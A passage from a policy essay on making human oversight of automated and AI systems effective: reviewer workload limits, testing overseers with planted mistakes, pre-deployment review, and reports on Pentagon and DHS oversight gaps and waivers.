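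But training records can shift blame back to the operator, since a company can use a certificate as evidence that the person should have known better. Limits on workload would be harder to misuse. A reviewer who gets 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, without a break. If a proper check takes five minutes, the employer needs more than four times as many reviewers or must give each one fewer cases. Neither the AI Act nor the directive sets a figure like this.

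### Testing the overseers

Another reply is to measure how well people oversee a machine by planting mistakes for them to find. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of fictional weapons into the X-rays of real bags. The software then displays a message saying that the image was a test, and records the result.

An overseer who catches 59 planted mistakes out of 59 has shown, with 95% confidence, that they would catch at least 95% of similar ones, since somebody with a rate of exactly 95% would manage a perfect score less than 5% of the time:

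0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

This would take about 12 weeks at one planted mistake per working day. An organisation could get an answer sooner by pooling results from several people, though the average could look good even if one of them approves everything.

Realistic mistakes are hard to plant. Easy ones will inflate the catch rate, and frequent ones may too, because people who find a mistake every day have more reason to keep looking than people who wait a year for a real one. Any dangerous command planted for the test should also be unable to run. But even an imperfect test would reveal a catch rate as low as 14%, which a list of the system's features would not.

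### Review before deployment

Green proposes moving the burden from individual overseers to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then get to review that justification before the agency could adopt the system.

Senior Pentagon reviewers check, before a system is fielded, whether the whole arrangement allows human judgement, but they all work inside the department. Similarly, most makers of the high-risk systems listed in the AI Act can assess their own compliance.

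Internal review also needs staff, and they have to be willing to say no. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the department's responsible AI guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

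The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the office that helps educate staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February, and the GAO thought the department was unlikely to fill the rest. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment". The guidelines come from a memo and are not binding in the way the weapons directive is, though the directive also requires AI in weapons to follow the department's ethical principles.

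Exceptions can weaken a review as much as a lack of staff. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security now requires human oversight for "high-impact" AI, but lets its chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. The officer must document the technical and operational reasons. If agencies also had to publish those reasons, along with their overseers' test results, outsiders could judge whether a promised human check would work before relying on it.
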